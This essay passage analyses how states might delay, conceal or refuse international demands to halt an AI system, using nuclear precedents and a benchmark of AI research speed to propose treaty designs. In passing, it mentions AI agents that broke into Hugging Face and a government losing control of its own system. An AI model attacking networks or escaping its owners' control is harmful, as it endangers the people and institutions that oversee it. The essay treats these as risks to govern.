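The numbers are hypothetical, but the rule helps explain why states that delay sometimes end up in serious trouble without having made an obvious mistake. If the chance of enforcement is 4% a month, waiting is the better choice every month. Yet the chance of avoiding enforcement for a whole year is 0.96^12, or about 61%, and for 17 months it is about 50%.

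The state also needs to weigh only the *extra* chance of attack that delay creates. Suppose it faces a 6% chance of attack each month if it delays and a 4% chance even if it complies. Delay then adds only 2 percentage points, an expected loss of 0.4, so the state still gains by delaying. This illustrates Pauly's point about Iraq with numbers, and the point applies to Iran too.

A state that delays may also outlast the pressure, as Iran did between 2003 and 2006. A government facing a demand to halt an AI system might hope for an election in the country making the demand, or for a rival to release a similar system and make the demand pointless.

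### Three months of AI research

How much a state gains from a month of delay depends on how fast the technology is moving. Iran bargained for 12 years before it got a deal that let it keep enriching uranium. AI research moves much faster, at least by one measure.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. The researchers gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model proposed experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them on one H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computing. A model that needed 20 hours to reach a score that took the best human expert 40 counted as twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert.

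Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models on this test has doubled about every 3.0 months. The NPT's notice period for withdrawal is also three months, so a state that continued its AI research during such a period would get about one doubling. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, which means efficiency would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 3.4 in three months.

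The same test gives a much slower rate, with performance doubling every 14.6 months, if we ignore the computing used and measure only the quality of the final results. The table applies both rates to some periods from the nuclear record and to the notice period in MIRI's draft AI agreement.

| Period | Length | Gain in research efficiency | Gain in final results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access deadline in the 2015 Iran deal | 24 days | 1.2 times | 1.04 times |
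| Notice to leave the NPT | 3 months | 2 times | 1.15 times |
| Notice to leave MIRI's draft agreement | 12 months | 16 times | 1.8 times |
| From the IAEA Board's finding on Iran to its referral | Almost 15 months | About 32 times | About 2 times |

The last two rows are extrapolations, because the fast trend had lasted less than a year when Jaffe and Sherburn measured it. The test also omits much of AI research, such as choosing a problem worth solving and managing the large groups of chips that companies use to train their best systems. The goals were clear and easy to score, and when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tried became roughly half as efficient. None of the solutions they classified contained a truly new idea.

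A doubling on this test would therefore not double a country's AI progress, let alone its military strength. But even a modest version of the trend changes the delay rule. If the gain from waiting doubled every three months while the loss from enforcement stayed at 20, the break-even chance would rise from 5% to 10% after three months and to 80% after a year, so a threat strong enough to deter the state at the start would soon be too weak.

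Because AI advances quickly, a state also has reason to delay a halt whether or not its rivals have stopped training their own systems. Halting alone would leave it behind rivals that are still training, and delaying would put it ahead if they have all stopped.

### Testing a likely order

These arguments suggest that the state would first classify the system and refuse to discuss it, then delay once others knew about it, then hide copies as the pressure grew. It would withdraw only if it had joined a treaty. The nuclear record supports most of this sequence, but two parts need changing.

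Non-acknowledgement is the easiest first response, since no treaty requires a state to declare an AI system. But a halt demand names a particular system, so whoever makes it must already know something about that system. Many of the most capable models are also commercial products, and a government cannot plausibly refuse to say whether a model exists while a company is selling it. Non-acknowledgement therefore suits military systems and models that a company keeps for its own use.

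Israel's silence also lasted because the United States kept silent too. A rival would usually have no reason to do the same. It might still stay silent to protect its sources. Coe and Vaynman note that publishing evidence of cheating may make later cheating harder for a government to detect.

The state would most likely delay once everyone knew that the system existed. It could agree that dangerous systems should stop, then ask whether the demand covers a later version, or a smaller model trained on the original's answers. Iran and the Europeans argued for a year about the meaning of "suspend". Many of the state's questions would be sincere, because inspectors would need a way to check chips without reading military secrets, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the state was negotiating in good faith.

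Instead of delaying, a government that did not need other countries' goodwill might refuse openly, as the United States did in September 2025 when it rejected international control of AI in general. China has shown more interest in appearing cooperative, so it would probably find delay more useful.

Concealment of copies would probably start earlier than the sequence suggests. Copying weights is far easier than moving Iraq's heavy equipment by truck, and any sensible developer keeps backups. The state could hide one by leaving it off a list, perhaps before the demand arrived. If even one undeclared copy were discovered, everything the state said afterward would be harder to believe, as happened to Iraq. A leading state might take that risk because it has little to fear from being caught, while a smaller one could lose its chips.

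Withdrawal is the least likely response because there is no AI treaty to leave. Even if there were one, a state might prefer to stay in it but stop cooperating, as Iran has done.

For a demand about a system that other states already know of, the most likely responses are therefore, in order:

1. Delay, or open refusal by a state that feels strong enough.
2. Concealment of spare copies, alongside the delay.
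3. Non-acknowledgement, which moves to first place if the system is secret.
4. Withdrawal, which would first require a treaty.

This ranking is a judgment based on a few cases. Its best-supported prediction is that a state would delay. Iran relied on delay most heavily, but Israel, Iraq and North Korea all used it at some stage.

### South Africa, Libya and New START

An obvious objection is that Israel, Iraq, North Korea and Iran are well known because they resisted. According to MIT, at least 29 countries have made some effort toward nuclear weapons. Ten never tried to build a bomb, and nine tried without succeeding. Shaw argues, in a broader criticism of Narang's book that also applies here, that we can learn nothing about the many states that never considered nuclear weapons by studying those that did.

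South Africa built nuclear weapons in the 1980s without other countries knowing for sure, then dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. In 1993 it announced what it had done and opened the former program to inspectors. Narang calls it the only hider that succeeded. But nobody forced South Africa to disarm. It did so when the Cold War was ending and its white minority government was preparing to give up power, so it had lost its main reasons for having a bomb.

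Libya is closer to a case of compliance under pressure. In December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain and the seizure of a shipment of centrifuge parts, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up a nuclear program that was still far from producing a bomb. Libya let foreign experts remove the equipment, and sanctions ended. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. NATO intervened because of his attacks on the uprising, not because of weapons, but other governments could still conclude that disarming had left him vulnerable.

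These cases suggest that compliance is more likely than the four main cases indicate, especially when a system has stopped being useful or never worked well. They are weaker evidence about a system that its owner still values and that is improving quickly.

The four states were also far weaker than the United States or China. Russia may be a better comparison. It had agreed with the United States in the New START treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons and accept inspections. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* recounts how Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine. Russia did so openly, said it would still observe the treaty's limits on weapon numbers, and did not withdraw. The United States responded by withholding its own information, but had no safe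 way to force its inspectors back into Russian missile bases.

Russia's example suggests that a leading AI state would feel less need to hide or make excuses, and so would be more likely to refuse openly. But Russia and the United States had for years let each other's inspectors into some of their most sensitive military sites, until the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the visits in 2020. Powerful states can accept inspection when they get the same access in return, which Iraq and Iran never got.

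A state might also fear its own system and want to stop it. A government might welcome a demand to halt it if agents like those that broke into Hugging Face had attacked the government's own networks. This is the most hopeful of the objections, but it has no good nuclear parallel, because a stored bomb does not act on its own.

Even so, a frightened government might shut the system down without letting anyone check. It would not want rivals to learn how badly it had lost control, and it might keep the weights to study what went wrong. Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 without witnesses and was unable to prove it over the next 12 years. A state that halted an AI system in the same way could appear to be delaying even if it was telling the truth.

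Some critics reject the nuclear comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on it and lists the common objections: AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons, is harder to detect, and belongs largely to private companies, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Most of these differences suggest that a state would resist a demand to halt an AI system more than it would resist nuclear inspection. Private ownership could reduce resistance, because a company may be less willing than an army to defy the law. But a company would normally obey its own government, which might itself be resisting the demand.

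### Making each response less attractive

The states making the demand could discourage delay by making enforcement more likely or more severe, but it would usually be better to reduce what the other state gains from delay. If an agreement required a disputed system to pause while the parties argued about access, the state would get no further use from the system however long it argued. The Europeans got something like this from Iran between 2003 and 2005, when its centrifuges stood idle during the talks. For AI, inspectors could have the power cut at the known data center on the first day, which would stop most large-scale training and use.

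Non-acknowledgement would be harder if states had to register large systems before anyone accused them. The owner of a military system could keep its details secret but would have to disclose that it existed, much as IAEA rules would require a state to disclose uranium it took out of safeguards to fuel a submarine.

A state that has hidden copies needs a reason to reveal them. Iraq found that each admission brought more suspicion and no relief from sanctions. An agreement could let states correct their first declaration without penalty for a set period, then impose heavy penalties for copies found later. A state would have to believe this promise, which would be difficult if the country making it also wanted to replace that state's government.

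The main problem with withdrawal is the notice period. MIRI's draft lengthens it to a year, which gives other states more time to react but would also give the departing state more time to work if it could hide chips. The halt should therefore stay in force until the notice expires and the state has given up its large groups of chips.

Inspection would be easier to accept if it revealed less. Baker recommends developing ways to check AI chips without exposing the data on them, and starting with a limited system that states can expand. Nuclear inspection grew this way, from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear facilities. Coe and Vaynman suggest an independent inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying. This would work if both sides trusted the inspectorate, but the United States used UN inspections in Iraq for spying, which gives other countries reason to be wary.

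Fairness would matter too, particularly to a leading state. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would take over all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to research that Hatz reviews. China would have the same objection to a demand that stopped its best system and left American ones running, and the United States would object in the reverse case. Both countries would be more likely to accept a demand that they halt comparable systems at the same time and let each other verify the halt.
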